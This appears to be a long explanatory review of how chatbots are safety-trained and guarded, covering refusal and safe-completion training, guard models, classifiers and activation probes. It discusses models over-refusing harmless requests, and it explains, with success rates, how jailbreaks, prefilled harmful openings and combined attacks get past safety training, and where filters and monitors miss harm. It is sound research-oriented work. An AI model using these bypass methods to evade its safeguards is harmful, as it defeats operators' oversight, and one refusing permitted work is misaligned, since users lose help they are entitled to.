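*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* describes how OpenAI trains a chatbot to apply its safety policies. OpenAI attaches the relevant policy to a prompt, instructs a reasoning model to consult it, and records the reasoning and the answer. A second model, also given the policy, filters out examples with unsafe answers. As in Meta's context distillation, the chatbot then trains on the remaining examples without the policy in the prompt, so it has to learn to recall the rules and apply them. Reinforcement learning then rewards the model based on whether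 it was right to refuse. *STAR-S* (2026) uses repeated rounds of supervised training to similar effect. The model writes reasoning about safety rules, a filter keeps the cases where it refused a harmful request or answered a harmless one, and the model trains on those cases in the next round.

The ability to reason doesn't make a model safer without this kind of training. In *Beyond SFT*, Jia, Baracaldo and Liu (2025) compared a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model with an ordinary chat model of the same size and architecture. On adversarial questions involving deception, the reasoning model scored 0.35 for safety on a scale from 0 to 1, and the chat model scored 0.91. Qwen3-8B can answer with or without a chain of thought, and turning it on lowered the model's score on the same questions from 0.90 to 0.71.

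Deliberative alignment also still trains models to either comply or refuse. OpenAI gave o3 two prompts that requested the same technical details about igniting a firework charge from a distance. The first read like an engineering exercise, and o3 answered it in full. The second sounded slightly more suspicious, and o3 replied only that it couldn't help. The information was equally dangerous in both cases, but o3 based its decision on what the wording suggested about the user.

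### Scoring the reply instead of the request

Safe-completion training, which OpenAI introduced with GPT-5, keeps the reasoning about policy but changes the aim. The supervised examples now show three kinds of reply: a full answer to a harmless request, general guidance where the details would be dangerous, and a refusal that gives a reason and suggests something else. During reinforcement learning, one reward model scores how well a reply complies with the safety policy (s) and another scores how helpful it is (h). Both scores run from 0 to 1, and the reward is their product:

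r = h · s

The helpfulness score can be high for a reply that does what the user asked, but also for one that serves the user's underlying needs through safe alternatives or a well-explained refusal. Suppose somebody asks how thieves steal cars. With invented scores, four possible replies would earn the following rewards:

| Reply | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working instructions | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
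| An overview with a few details too many | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| A general overview and advice for owners | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.70 |
| "I can't help with that" | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |

Multiplying the scores prevents helpfulness from making up for a severe violation. A curt refusal is safe but scores low. Under the older approach, it would have received full marks if the policy classed the request as forbidden, so training did not reward the model for offering anything more.

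OpenAI also changed its policy on illegal activity, which used to depend on whether the user was seeking advice or instructions for wrongdoing. It now depends on whether the reply would make harm materially easier, so the model can give a broad overview of car thieves' methods. Intent still matters. If a user announces a plan to blow up a building, the model should refuse even general information that it would otherwise give.

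For example, GPT-5 declined to give specifications when asked the engineering version of the firework question, but it pointed to safety standards and licensed professionals and offered to draft a list of questions for a supplier.

### OpenAI's test of safe completions

OpenAI compared two pairs of models. The first pair was two versions of a model similar to o4-mini, one trained with refusal training and the other with safe completions. They had the same architecture, the same amount of safety training and the same other training, so differences between them should come from the type of safety training. The second pair was the deployed models o3 and GPT-5 Thinking. These also differed in many other ways, including general ability, so GPT-5 Thinking's better results can't all be attributed to safe completions.

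The test used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic. A reasoning model sorted them into benign, malicious and dual-use. A prompt was dual-use if the user's purpose was unclear and the answer could serve either a legitimate or a harmful purpose. Each chatbot wrote four replies to each prompt. Automated graders marked every reply as safe or unsafe under OpenAI's policy and scored the safe ones for helpfulness from 1 (no value) to 4 (a full answer).

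| Type of request | Safe completions against refusal training, matched pair | GPT-5 Thinking against o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | Similar safety, slightly more helpful | Safer and more helpful |
| Dual-use | Safer, slightly more helpful | Safer by 9 percentage points, more helpful |
| Malicious | Similar safety, more helpful by over 1 point | Safer by 10 percentage points, much more helpful |

In the matched pair, safe completions improved safety on requests with an unclear purpose, where refusal training had been weakest. Helpfulness scores also rose sharply on malicious requests, but they covered only safe replies, so the gain doesn't mean the model was helping with crimes. A bare refusal scores 1, while a refusal with useful safety information or a suitable alternative can score 2 or 3. The model became slightly less safe on malicious requests about illegal activity, although OpenAI suggests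 these extra failures were probably minor.

The safe-completion models' unsafe replies tended to be less dangerous. In a separate test with 620 prompts on biological risks, graders rated 42.7% of o3's unsafe replies as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5's. In the matched pair, the models were about equally safe on these prompts, and the safe-completion model was roughly half a point more helpful.

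OpenAI's automated graders applied the company's own policy, which could favour a model trained to follow it. Human reviewers, who did not see the policy, compared replies to 2,000 of the prompts, all about illegal behaviour. In the matched pair, they rated 90% of the safe-completion model's replies as safe, against 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model more helpful in 30%, and the rest were ties. GPT-5 led o3 by similar margins, 90% to 85% on safety and 56% to 32% on helpfulness. These ratings make it less likely that the graders' result comes only from how OpenAI defines safety.

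An outside benchmark suggests that general answers are a less reliable solution than they seem. In *OpenSafeIntent*, Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026) built 115 sets of prompts, each with a benign, a dual-use and a malicious version of the same task. This makes it easier to tell whether a model responds to the user's purpose or just to the topic. They scored 20 models by multiplying safety by helpfulness, much as OpenAI's reward does. The best model, GPT-5.4, averaged 0.56 out of 1, though a perfect score is hardly possible because malicious requests leave little room for safe help.

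On the dual-use prompts, high-level answers were unsafe surprisingly often. An answer without step-by-step instructions can still explain how something works or where its weak points are. Replies that proposed a safer task and gave concrete help with it were much less likely to be unsafe. Models were also less consistently safe when users asked for an explanation or help with a fault than when they asked for a plan, perhaps because a request for steps looks more obviously risky. Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the answers and was also one of the models tested. Safe-completion training rewards good alternatives and also permits high-level answers. The benchmark doesn't isolate the effect of any training method, but its results support the first practice more than the second.

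### Does reinforcement learning generalise better than imitation?

Most of these methods combine supervised training with reinforcement learning, so their success doesn't show how much each contributes. In *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) ran one of the more careful comparisons, using a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters. After a short round of supervised training, they trained it further in several ways, with the same prompts and amount of computation. One version imitated the reasoning and answers of DeepSeek-R1, a larger reasoning model. Another learned from ranked pairs of replies with a variant of DPO. Two more used reinforcement learning, one with a chain of thought and one without.

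Reinforcement learning with reasoning gave the best balance between resisting jailbreaks and answering harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. Averaged over four attacks, even reinforcement learning without reasoning did better than supervised training with it, although the supervised reasoning model was safer against one attack that used access to the model's internals. The supervised models overfitted to the kinds of prompts in their training data, and adding more harmful prompts barely made them safer.

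The experiments by Xue and colleagues allow a similar comparison. With the same refusal data and general examples, the same Llama 3 model refused 95.8% of school maths problems after supervised training and none after reinforcement learning. But after reinforcement learning, it still refused 98.5% of the hard lookalikes. So reinforcement learning stopped refusal from spreading to unrelated topics, but it didn't teach the model to tell dangerous requests from harmless ones that resemble them.

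How well imitation works also depends on whether the examples suit the model. Jia and colleagues used STAR-1, a published dataset of safety reasoning by DeepSeek-R1. Supervised training on it raised the safety score of a model derived from DeepSeek-R1 by 0.39, but raised that of IBM's Granite by only 0.02. Granite had been the safer model before training but scored lower afterwards. The researchers think the DeepSeek model benefited more because the examples already resembled its own writing. In an initial comparison on the DeepSeek model, reinforcement learning with the same dataset improved both safety and maths results more than supervised training did.

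Other results are less favourable to reinforcement learning. *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared several training methods on models of different sizes. Supervised training on STAR-1 gave a higher average safety score than a plain form of reinforcement learning, with 82.8 against 78.7 for a 7-billion-parameter model and 87.2 against 82.1 for one twice as large. Part of this lead came from tests of whether the model's reasoning had correctly identified the danger. Reinforcement learning did better at both sizes on WildJailbreak, a set of disguised harmful requests. A reward based only on whether the response is safe may do little to improve the reasoning behind it.

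Combining supervised training with reinforcement learning often works better than using either alone. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Internalizing Safety Understanding in Large Reasoning Models via Verification*, tested a 14-billion-parameter model on a set of jailbreaks called Fortress. The attacks succeeded 52.6% of the time before safety training, 28.2% after supervised training on STAR-1, 12.2% after reinforcement learning, and 7.8% after both in turn. The reinforcement learning used STAR-1's prompts and thousands of others, so the extra data may explain some of its advantage over supervised training.

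Zhang and colleagues also found that training a model to give safer answers did not necessarily make it better at recognising them. They asked each model whether given answers were safe and scored its judgements from 0 to 100, where random guessing would score about 60. Supervised training on STAR-1 lowered the 14-billion-parameter model's score from 71.1 to 53.9, while reinforcement learning raised it only slightly, from 71.1 to 73.4.

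So they tried a different kind of supervised training. The model learned from about 6,000 expert critiques of answers, mostly explanations of why one of its own answers was or wasn't safe, and received no examples of how to answer. Its score for judging safety rose to 89.3, and the success rate of the Fortress attacks fell to 19.2%, well below the rate after imitating STAR-1's safe answers. This suggests that supervised training is weak partly because of what the examples teach. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) similarly concludes that supervised training in general can generalise as well as reinforcement learning, or better, when the data is suitable.

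### Why training needs harmless prompts too

Reinforcement learning can also cause over-refusal. When Kim and colleagues first trained only on harmful prompts, with a reward for safe replies, the reward soon stopped rising and the replies became very short. Refusing every prompt was enough to get the top score, and the model began refusing harmless and ambiguous requests as well. The algorithm they used learns by comparing several replies to the same prompt. Once every reply is a refusal with the same top score, the algorithm has no differences to learn from, and training no longer encourages the model to think about the request.

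Mixing in harmless prompts with a separate reward for helpfulness fixed this, and the model went back to writing longer reasoning, including on harmful prompts. Adding harmless prompts that looked suspicious reduced unnecessary refusals further without making the model less safe. A larger share of harmful prompts in the mix made the model safer but also more likely to refuse.

When Sun and colleagues added such prompts to their own method, their model's refusal rate on harmless requests fell from 47.7% to 22.3%, averaged over three tests, and its average safety score fell from 99.0% to 96.1%. One of the tests came from the same collection as the added training prompts, but refusals also fell on the other two, from 42% to 10% and from 36% to 18%. Before any safety training, the model had refused only 4.7% of the harmless requests.

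## How do prompts and filters around the model work?

Guardrails do not change the model's weights, so they avoid the side effects that safety training can have on unrelated answers. They range from a sentence in the system prompt to classifiers that take months to develop.

### Instructions in the system prompt

The lightest guardrail is a short instruction such as "Refuse requests for malicious code". The model processes the instruction and the user's message as one text, so the instruction can only make a refusal more likely. The instruction produces no score or record, so an operator has to read conversations to find out when it fails.

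In *Auto-Tuning Safety Guardrails for Black-Box Large Language Models*, Abdulkadir (2025) tested four such instructions on Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open chat model. With all four in the prompt, the model gave harmful answers to 25 of 50 malware requests, compared with 24 without them. Fifty prompts are too few to rule out a modest benefit. A small general-purpose classifier added about a tenth of a second per reply to the roughly eight seconds the model took to write it.

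### Keyword lists and DeepSeek's second check

A keyword list takes almost no computing power to run, but if it blocks messages directly, it also blocks harmless ones that contain a listed word. DeepSeek, the Chinese company behind the R1 and V3 models, instead uses a list to choose which conversations to check more closely.

After each round of conversation, DeepSeek's service checks the user's query against a list of terms that often come up in ethical and safety matters. It sends the dialogue with a fixed review prompt to DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose chat model, only if it finds a match. The prompt tells V3 to act as a content safety manager and gives it eleven numbered standards.

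The first standard includes a warning that the question may be a jailbreak, and it counts unsafe content as a violation even if the reply has a disclaimer. Others cover local law, discrimination, illegal activity, self-harm and private data. Some have little to do with dangerous knowledge, such as those the assistant breaks by promising to send an email it cannot send or by predicting that the stock market will crash within six months. V3 writes an analysis and then lists the numbers of any standards the reply broke, or −1 if it broke none. The service uses this result to decide whether to retract the reply.

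This takes little compute because V3 reviews only the conversations that match the list. But a query with none of the listed words never reaches V3, however harmful the reply. V3 also reviews a conversation only after the round is over, so a user may have read the reply before it is removed. The system is part of DeepSeek's service, so anyone who downloads R1's weights doesn't get it, which is why DeepSeek recommends that developers build something similar.

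### Guard models

A guard model is a language model trained to judge whether text is safe. Meta's Llama Guard, released in December 2023, is an early example. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (*Llama Guard*, 2023) trained the smallest Llama 2 model on three quarters of a dataset of 13,997 prompts and replies that Meta's expert testers had labelled. Training ran for only 500 steps on one machine with eight processors.

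For each check, the guard model receives an instruction to judge either the user or the assistant, a numbered list of forbidden categories with descriptions, the conversation, and the required output format. The first token it writes is "safe" or "unsafe". If it writes "unsafe", it lists the violated categories on a second line. In one of Meta's examples, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America, and the assistant suggests stealing one from a zoo. The user's message is safe, but the assistant's reply is unsafe and falls under criminal planning.

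The probability of the first token also serves as a score. If the model gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.7, a filter with a threshold of 0.5 blocks the text, while one with a threshold of 0.8 lets it through. The names of settings can be misleading. Abdulkadir's "mild" filter blocked replies at 0.5 and the "strict" one at 0.8, so the strict filter would block fewer of the same replies.

Because the categories are part of the input, an operator can change the policy by editing text. This only works if the model judges by the list in the input rather than by categories it learned in training. Inan and colleagues therefore altered some of the training examples. In some they deleted categories that the text didn't violate, and in others they deleted every category the text did violate and changed the correct answer to "safe". They also shuffled the category numbers. A request for an illegal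 gun should then be labeled safe if the operator's list doesn't mention weapons.

The Qwen team at Alibaba trained a more recent family of guard models on far more data. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), the training set had more than 1.19 million examples, and the models support 119 languages and dialects. The team paired harmful prompts with harmless ones of similar form, such as "How to make a bomb" and "How to make a cake", so that the models would not learn to treat "make" as a warning sign.

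Qwen3Guard has a third label, "controversial", for text that some policies would allow and others forbid. To find such text, the team trained some models to be strict and others to be lenient, and applied the label where their classifications differed. An operator can run the guard model in strict mode, which treats controversial text as unsafe, or in loose mode, which treats it as safe.

The choice of mode has a large effect on the results. The report gives F1 scores, which combine the share of harmful text caught with the share of flagged text that was harmful. On the Aegis prompt set, the largest Qwen3Guard model scored 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode. On OpenAI's moderation set, which has a more permissive policy, it scored 68.8 in strict mode and 81.3 in loose mode. The headline average of 90.0 across seven English prompt sets uses the better mode for each set. Using one mode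 for all seven sets would give an average of about 86, slightly below the 87.0 of PolyGuard, an older guard model.

Llama Guard and the standard version of Qwen3Guard classify a complete text, but chatbots usually show their replies as they write them. Rechecking the whole reply every few words takes more computation as the reply grows. The Qwen team therefore built a streaming version, which labels each new token without processing the earlier ones again. It flags a reply only after two suspicious tokens in a row, so one odd token doesn't interrupt a harmless answer. In 86% of test replies, the first flag fell in the sentence that human annotators had marked as the start of the unsafe content. The streaming version's F1 scores were about two points lower on average, because it must classify each token without the text that follows.

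Guard models also add delay and cost to every request they check. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* notes that an input check can often run alongside the main model, while an output check may have to hold back text before the user sees it. Artificial Analysis made the comparison in partnership with NVIDIA, whose guard models were among those tested. The benchmark reports missed harm and blocked safe content separately. The operator of a children's service may accept many false alarms to avoid one miss, while the operator of a creative writing tool may prefer the opposite.

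### Classifiers for one narrow danger

A general guard model has to handle many kinds of harmful content, from insults to explosives. The classifiers that Sharma and colleagues built at Anthropic in 2025 focused on a few extreme dangers, and the more usable version covered only chemical weapons.

Development of the classifiers starts with a "constitution", which here means written lists of forbidden and permitted topics. For example, purifying restricted chemicals is forbidden, while school chemistry and cooking chemistry are permitted. A language model without safety training writes requests and answers for both lists, and software produces variations of them, including translations, paraphrases and known kinds of jailbreak. The permitted list helps the classifiers learn where the boundary lies, so they are less likely to flag harmless mentions of chemistry.

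One classifier checks the user's message and the other checks the reply. After every token, the output classifier estimates how likely the complete reply is to be harmful, and the software stops the reply once this estimate passes a threshold. In a test with 10,000 replies to jailbreak attempts, 117 had already revealed harmful information when the classifier stopped them.

The prototype that outside testers attacked refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai. For the later version, the team greatly expanded the permitted list and adjusted the thresholds. That version raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 extra refusals in the 5,000 conversations the team sampled.

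The reported overhead of 23.7% is relative to the cost of running the chatbot itself, estimated from Anthropic's prices for each model. The average conversation in the estimate had about 19,300 tokens of input and 600 tokens of output. Input therefore made up about 97% of the text the classifiers processed, and most of the overhead came from running long conversations through a second model.

### Probes on the model's activations

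A separate classifier processes the conversation from scratch, although the chatbot has just done the same. A probe avoids this duplication by using the activations that the chatbot computes anyway. In its simplest form, it calculates one score for each token:

z = w · x + b

Here x is the list of activations at that token, and w and b are numbers learned from labelled examples. A positive z means that the text is probably harmful. *Constitutional Classifiers++* estimates that a probe on every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many. But a probe needs the model's activations, and a company that only rents the model through an online interface usually can't access them.

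The system still has to turn thousands of token scores into one decision, and averaging them works badly for long texts. Suppose ten consecutive tokens in a 10,000-token document score 8 and the rest score −2. The average is −1.99, so the document looks harmless. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, tried several alternatives at Google DeepMind. One calculates a weighted average for every run of ten tokens and takes the highest, which here would be 8. This let them train probes on short texts and use them on long ones. Training directly on long texts would have cost over ten times as much for similar results.

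Google has since deployed probes in Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. These requests are hard to filter because they closely resemble ordinary security work. In the researchers' tests, the best probes were about as accurate as a prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash model, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

Using two thresholds worked better still. The system passed requests that the probe scored below the lower threshold and treated those above the upper one as attacks. A language model decided the rest, about 8% of the total. The combination made fewer errors than either the probe or the language model alone, although the margin of uncertainty was wide. It did little to stop adaptive attacks.

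### Anthropic's 2026 system

Anthropic's second generation of classifiers also combines a probe with a language model. The first generation judged requests and replies separately, but some replies look harmless unless they are read alongside the request. Before settling on the current design, Anthropic tried a single "exchange classifier" that checks each reply together with the conversation that led to it. This worked better but used 50% more compute than the previous classifiers.

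To save money, the team then put a model about a third of the size in front of the larger one. The small model passed on about 10% of exchanges, but it had to check all of them, so it accounted for about 77% of the system's cost. Replacing it with a probe removed most of that expense.

In the final version, the probe checks every exchange while the chatbot is writing and escalates about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5. The system then combines the two scores:

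z_final = 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_classifier

Suppose the probe gives an exchange a score of 2 and the classifier gives it −3. The final score is 1.10 − 1.35 = −0.25, so with an invented threshold of zero, the reply would continue. If the classifier gave −1 instead, the final score would be 0.65 and the system would block the reply. Unlike the probe in Google's design, this one cannot block a reply by itself, but its score still counts after escalation. Combining the scores helps because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes.

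The published figures for the two generations are easy to misread, because they measure different things.

| | 2025 system | 2026 system |
|---|---|---|
| Checks all traffic | Input and output classifiers | A probe |
| Reported overhead | 23.7% of the chatbot's own running cost | 3.5% of the previous classifiers' cost |
| Reported refusals | 0.38 percentage points more than without classifiers | 0.05% of all queries |
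| Traffic used to measure refusals | 5,000 Claude.ai conversations | One month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the new system adds roughly 1% to the cost of running a chatbot when applied to Claude Opus 4.0 traffic. The 3.5% compares the new system's cost with that of the older classifiers, which added 23.7%. The 1% figure is plausible, since 3.5% of 23.7% is about 0.8%, although the older classifiers in the two comparisons were not identical.

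The improvement in refusals is less certain. Anthropic describes the 0.05% as refusals of harmless queries and calls it an 87% drop from the first generation. But *Constitutional Classifiers++* defines it as the share of all queries refused, which would include harmful ones, while the 2025 figure counted only the increase over what the chatbot already refused. In the 2026 comparison, a system of the older type refused 0.073% of traffic, so the like-for-like reduction is about a third. The two intermediate versions refused even less, 0.038% and 0.036%, but took far more compute to run.

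### Why most blocks can be mistakes

If harmful conversations are rare enough, most of the conversations that even a very accurate filter blocks will be harmless. For example, suppose 100 out of a million conversations are harmful and a filter catches 95 of them. For simplicity, we can treat the two published refusal figures as false-alarm rates.

| False-alarm rate | Harmful conversations blocked | Harmless conversations blocked | Share of blocks that are correct |
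|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 95 | about 500 | 16% |
| 0.38% | 95 | about 3,800 | 2% |

Catching all 100 harmful conversations would barely change these shares. At a false-alarm rate of 0.05%, the share of correct blocks would rise from 16% to about 17%. The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.01% for half of the blocks to be correct. The share also depends on how often the service's users have harmful conversations. If 1,000 of the million conversations were harmful, about 66% of the blocks would be correct at the 0.05% rate.

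This arithmetic explains why Anthropic's probe escalates suspicious exchanges instead of blocking them. If the probe blocked 5.5% of the million conversations, it would cut off 55,000 conversations to stop at most 100 harmful ones. Escalation lets the first check be oversensitive, because a false alarm there only leads to some extra computation.

A filter's average accuracy is a poor guide to how it will work in practice. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) tested a probe that monitored AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in several steps. The probe scored a random harmful case higher than a random harmless one about 92% of the time. But at a threshold meant to give 5% false alarms, it caught none of the 38 harmful cases, though Gao considers that too few cases for a firm conclusion. Thresholds meant to give 10% false alarms produced 19% to 20% in the test.

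Repeated checks make a false alarm more likely. If each check has an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, a harmless task with 100 checks has about a 10% chance of triggering at least one. An operator therefore needs to know the false-alarm rate per task or conversation as well as per check.

### What guardrails do better than training

Operators can change guardrails quickly, which is useful when a new product blocks too much. With Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, some blocked requests go to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, so the user still gets an answer. Anthropic deliberately made its classifiers stricter than those of earlier models. According to IlSoftware.it's *Claude Fable 5* (2026), the company expected fewer than 5% of sessions to switch models, but users soon reported many false alarms, including one triggered by standard cancer terminology.

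The day after the launch, the question "What is protein?" triggered a switch, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, but it got a normal answer by the time the article appeared. Two months after the launch, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced an update that cut biology-related switches by about 85% in the company's tests. Retraining the chatbot to fix such mistakes could have changed its answers on other subjects too.

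Guardrails also allow different rules for different customers. Anthropic released one model in two configurations, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fable 5 is for general use and has additional safeguards against high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity, while access to Mythos 5 is restricted. With a guard model such as Llama Guard, a hospital and a game studio could use the same chatbot with different lists of forbidden categories. Refusals trained into the weights are harder to vary by customer, because every customer gets the same weights.

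A filter can also leave an audit trail, which a refusal by the chatbot itself does not provide. An operator can store the filter's score, the threshold and the rule that the text broke, then count how often each rule led to a block and reread the disputed cases. DeepSeek's reviewer also writes out its reasons, although a model's explanation may not reflect what led to its verdict.

### What guardrails cannot do

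A filter can block an answer but can't write a safer one. A safer answer has to come from the chatbot, which can learn to write one through safe-completion training, or from a replacement model. DeepSeek tested R1 on 1,120 questions about sensitive subjects, with and without its risk control system. The system cut unsafe answers from 25.2% to 8.5% but raised rejections from 5.6% to 27.3%. The share of safe, relevant answers fell from about 69% to 64%, because the system rejected some good answers along with the bad ones.

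Most filters also judge one message or conversation at a time. Somebody working on a harmful project can ask about different parts of it on different days, and each question may look just like one from a student or an engineer. Lowering the filter's threshold would flag more of these questions, but also more harmless ones. To find evidence of intent, an operator has to look for patterns across the account's conversations. That is one reason Anthropic combines its classifiers with access controls and offline monitoring.

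## Why can safety training miss harmful requests or wear off?

Safety-trained chatbots refuse most harmful requests that are stated plainly. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) tested GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude v1.3 on 32 such requests. Asked directly, GPT-4 answered one and Claude answered none. But for every request, at least one of 28 jailbreaks worked on each model. On a larger set of 317 requests, the three strongest jailbreaks together got answers to 96% from GPT-4 and 99% from Claude.

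### Conflicting goals and gaps in coverage

Wei and colleagues trace these failures to two causes, one of which is "competing objectives". A chatbot learns to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. A jailbreak can set these goals against each other, so that refusing would mean disobeying an instruction or continuing the text in an unlikely way. In one test, the researchers added instructions that clashed with the usual wording of refusals, and GPT-4 answered 25% of the harmful requests. When they reversed the instructions, it answered none, so the extra text alone did not cause it to answer.

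A larger model or more data would not remove this conflict, because the conflict is part of the training objective. For example, the KL penalty in RLHF leaves some probability that the model will comply with a harmful request.

The other cause is "mismatched generalisation". Pretraining covers many languages, formats and styles, while safety training uses far fewer examples. A model may therefore understand a request in a form that its safety examples never included, and answer it like any other request. More capable models can be more vulnerable to this. GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly failed to understand harmful requests in one unusual format, so it rarely gave a harmful answer. GPT-4 could read the format and answered 34% of them.

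Training a model against known attacks can leave it vulnerable to others. Claude v1.3 refused every harmful request that used role play, and even a harmless question phrased the same way, but other kinds of jailbreak still worked. Combinations were especially effective. One combination got GPT-4 to answer 94% of the harmful requests, although none of the techniques in it had worked on more than half of them alone. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) attributes such results to mismatched generalisation: a model may resist several techniques separately but fail when an attacker combines them, because the combination is less similar to anything in the safety data.

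Wei and colleagues conclude that safeguards need to be about as sophisticated as the model they protect. This applies to filters too, since a small classifier may be unable to interpret a disguised request that the chatbot can. A probe avoids part of this problem because it uses the chatbot's own processing of the text.

The researchers could not see either company's training data, so their evidence for the two causes is indirect. They also counted any on-topic answer as a success, whether or not it was accurate.

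### Refusals that depend on their first words

Even when safety training covers a request, it may mainly affect the first few words of the reply. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that Llama-2-7B-Chat began its replies to 96% of harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Such openings can prevent most harmful replies even in a model without safety training. When the researchers made the Llama-2 base model start its reply with one of five stock refusals, its rate of harmful replies fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the wording. The base model had already learned from ordinary text that an apology usually leads to a refusal.

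To see where safety training had changed the model, they had a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo write harmful answers to 330 instructions. They gave the beginning of each answer to both the safety-trained model and its base model, and compared the two predictions for the next token. They repeated this at every position k:

Dₖ = KL(π_aligned(· | x, y₁ … yₖ₋₁) ‖ π_base(· | x, y₁ … yₖ₋₁))

Here x is the instruction, y₁ … yₖ₋₁ is the harmful answer up to that point, and the dot stands for every possible next token. Dₖ is zero when the two models make the same prediction. For both Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, the divergence was much larger at the first few tokens than later. The safety-trained model gave a different reply much higher probability at the start, but once a harmful answer was under way, it continued much as the base model would.

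A model can look very safe in ordinary tests if safety training has changed only how its answers begin. The probability of a harmful answer is the probability of its first token multiplied by the probability of the rest given that token. If training lowers the first probability from 0.5 to 0.001 and leaves the second at 0.8, the probability of the whole answer falls from 0.4 to 0.0008. But if the first token is already in place, the probability of a harmful answer is 0.8. In an actual test, Llama-2-7B-Chat produced harmful content 42.1% of the time when given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, and 57.0% of the time when given the first 40.

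Qi and colleagues call this "shallow safety alignment". It helps explain why several attacks work, including automatically optimised prompts that make a compliant opening more likely. Sampling many replies can also work, because one may start without a refusal.

### Why training concentrates on the opening

The training data rarely teaches a model to change what it does later in a harmful reply. People who write example refusals don't write half of a harmful answer and then stop. Reinforcement learning does train on the model's own replies, but as Qi and colleagues point out, a model that nearly always opens with a refusal hardly ever produces the harmful openings that training would need to penalise.

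In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) add an explanation based on the size of the training updates. In supervised training, the upward push on the score of each token in the example response is 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. If the base model gives the first word of a refusal a probability of 0.05, the push is 0.95. After "I cannot fulfil your", it might give "request" a probability of 0.95, so the push is only 0.05. Most of the learning then happens at the start of the refusal, even though the example contains all of it.

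The researchers prove that supervised refusal training and DPO mainly change the opening of a response if the base model is nearly certain of each later token and the training steps are small enough. Real models only partly meet the first condition. In Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the average probability of the next refusal token rose sharply after the first few positions but levelled off at around 0.5, where training still pushes on the token at about half the maximum strength. The theory therefore accounts better for the larger change in the opening than for how little the later tokens change.

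### Training models to recover

If the problem is that training never shows models how to stop partway through a harmful answer, developers can add examples that do. Qi and colleagues wrote 256 "safety recovery examples", each with a harmful instruction and a refusal. Half of the time, they put up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer before the refusal. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat further on these examples, together with its own answers to ordinary instructions so that it would keep its general abilities.

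| Condition | Attack success before | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens of a harmful answer already written | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| First 40 tokens already written | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Automatically optimised prompts | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Altered sampling settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The training only slightly reduced the model's general usefulness. Its win rate against an older OpenAI model fell from 51.8% to 49.5%. Safety improved most where the test most resembled the training examples, and optimised prompts still succeeded almost a fifth of the time.

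Fang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *SafeThinker*, used the same recipe on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. When ten tokens of a harmful answer were already written, the attack success rate fell from 81.5% to 0.6%. The recipe also helped against five kinds of jailbreak prompt, and the success rate of the most effective kind fell from 23.0% to 6.6%.

Lyu and colleagues doubted that a deeper version of the same protection would be enough, because a model tends to continue consistently with the preceding text at any point in a reply. So they tested what happens when harmful text appears partway through a refusal. They further trained Llama-2-7B-Chat in three ways and measured how often attacks succeeded when the reply contained 50 tokens of harmful text.

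| Further training | Harmful text at the start | Harmful text partway through a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Plain refusals | 80.4% | 80.4% |
| Recovery from harmful openings | 9.0% | 22.3% |
| Recovery from harmful text at any point | 11.0% | 3.4% |

For the third kind, the researchers tried 32 positions in each refusal and trained the model on the one where it was most likely to continue the harmful text. This also cut the success rate of optimised prompts from 34.5% in the original model to 2.5%. Training on more plain refusals had almost no effect. Each kind of recovery training worked best on the situation it covered, so mismatched generalisation affects these remedies too.

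### What safety training changes inside the network

Outsiders rarely know exactly what a real chatbot's safety data covered. Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* by building an artificial language. Each input combined operations with objects, because an operation such as "design" is harmless with "cycle" but not with "bomb". They taught small models to carry out the operations, then used supervised training, DPO and a method called unlearning to make the models output a special "null" token for unsafe combinations.

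The researchers subtracted the weights before safety training from the weights after it to get the change, ΔW. For a layer with input x, safety training adds ΔW · x to the layer's output. This term was close to zero for safe inputs and much larger for unsafe ones. It also pointed mostly in directions that the original weights hardly used. A small change to the weights could therefore push safe and unsafe inputs into separate clusters, especially in the deeper layers.

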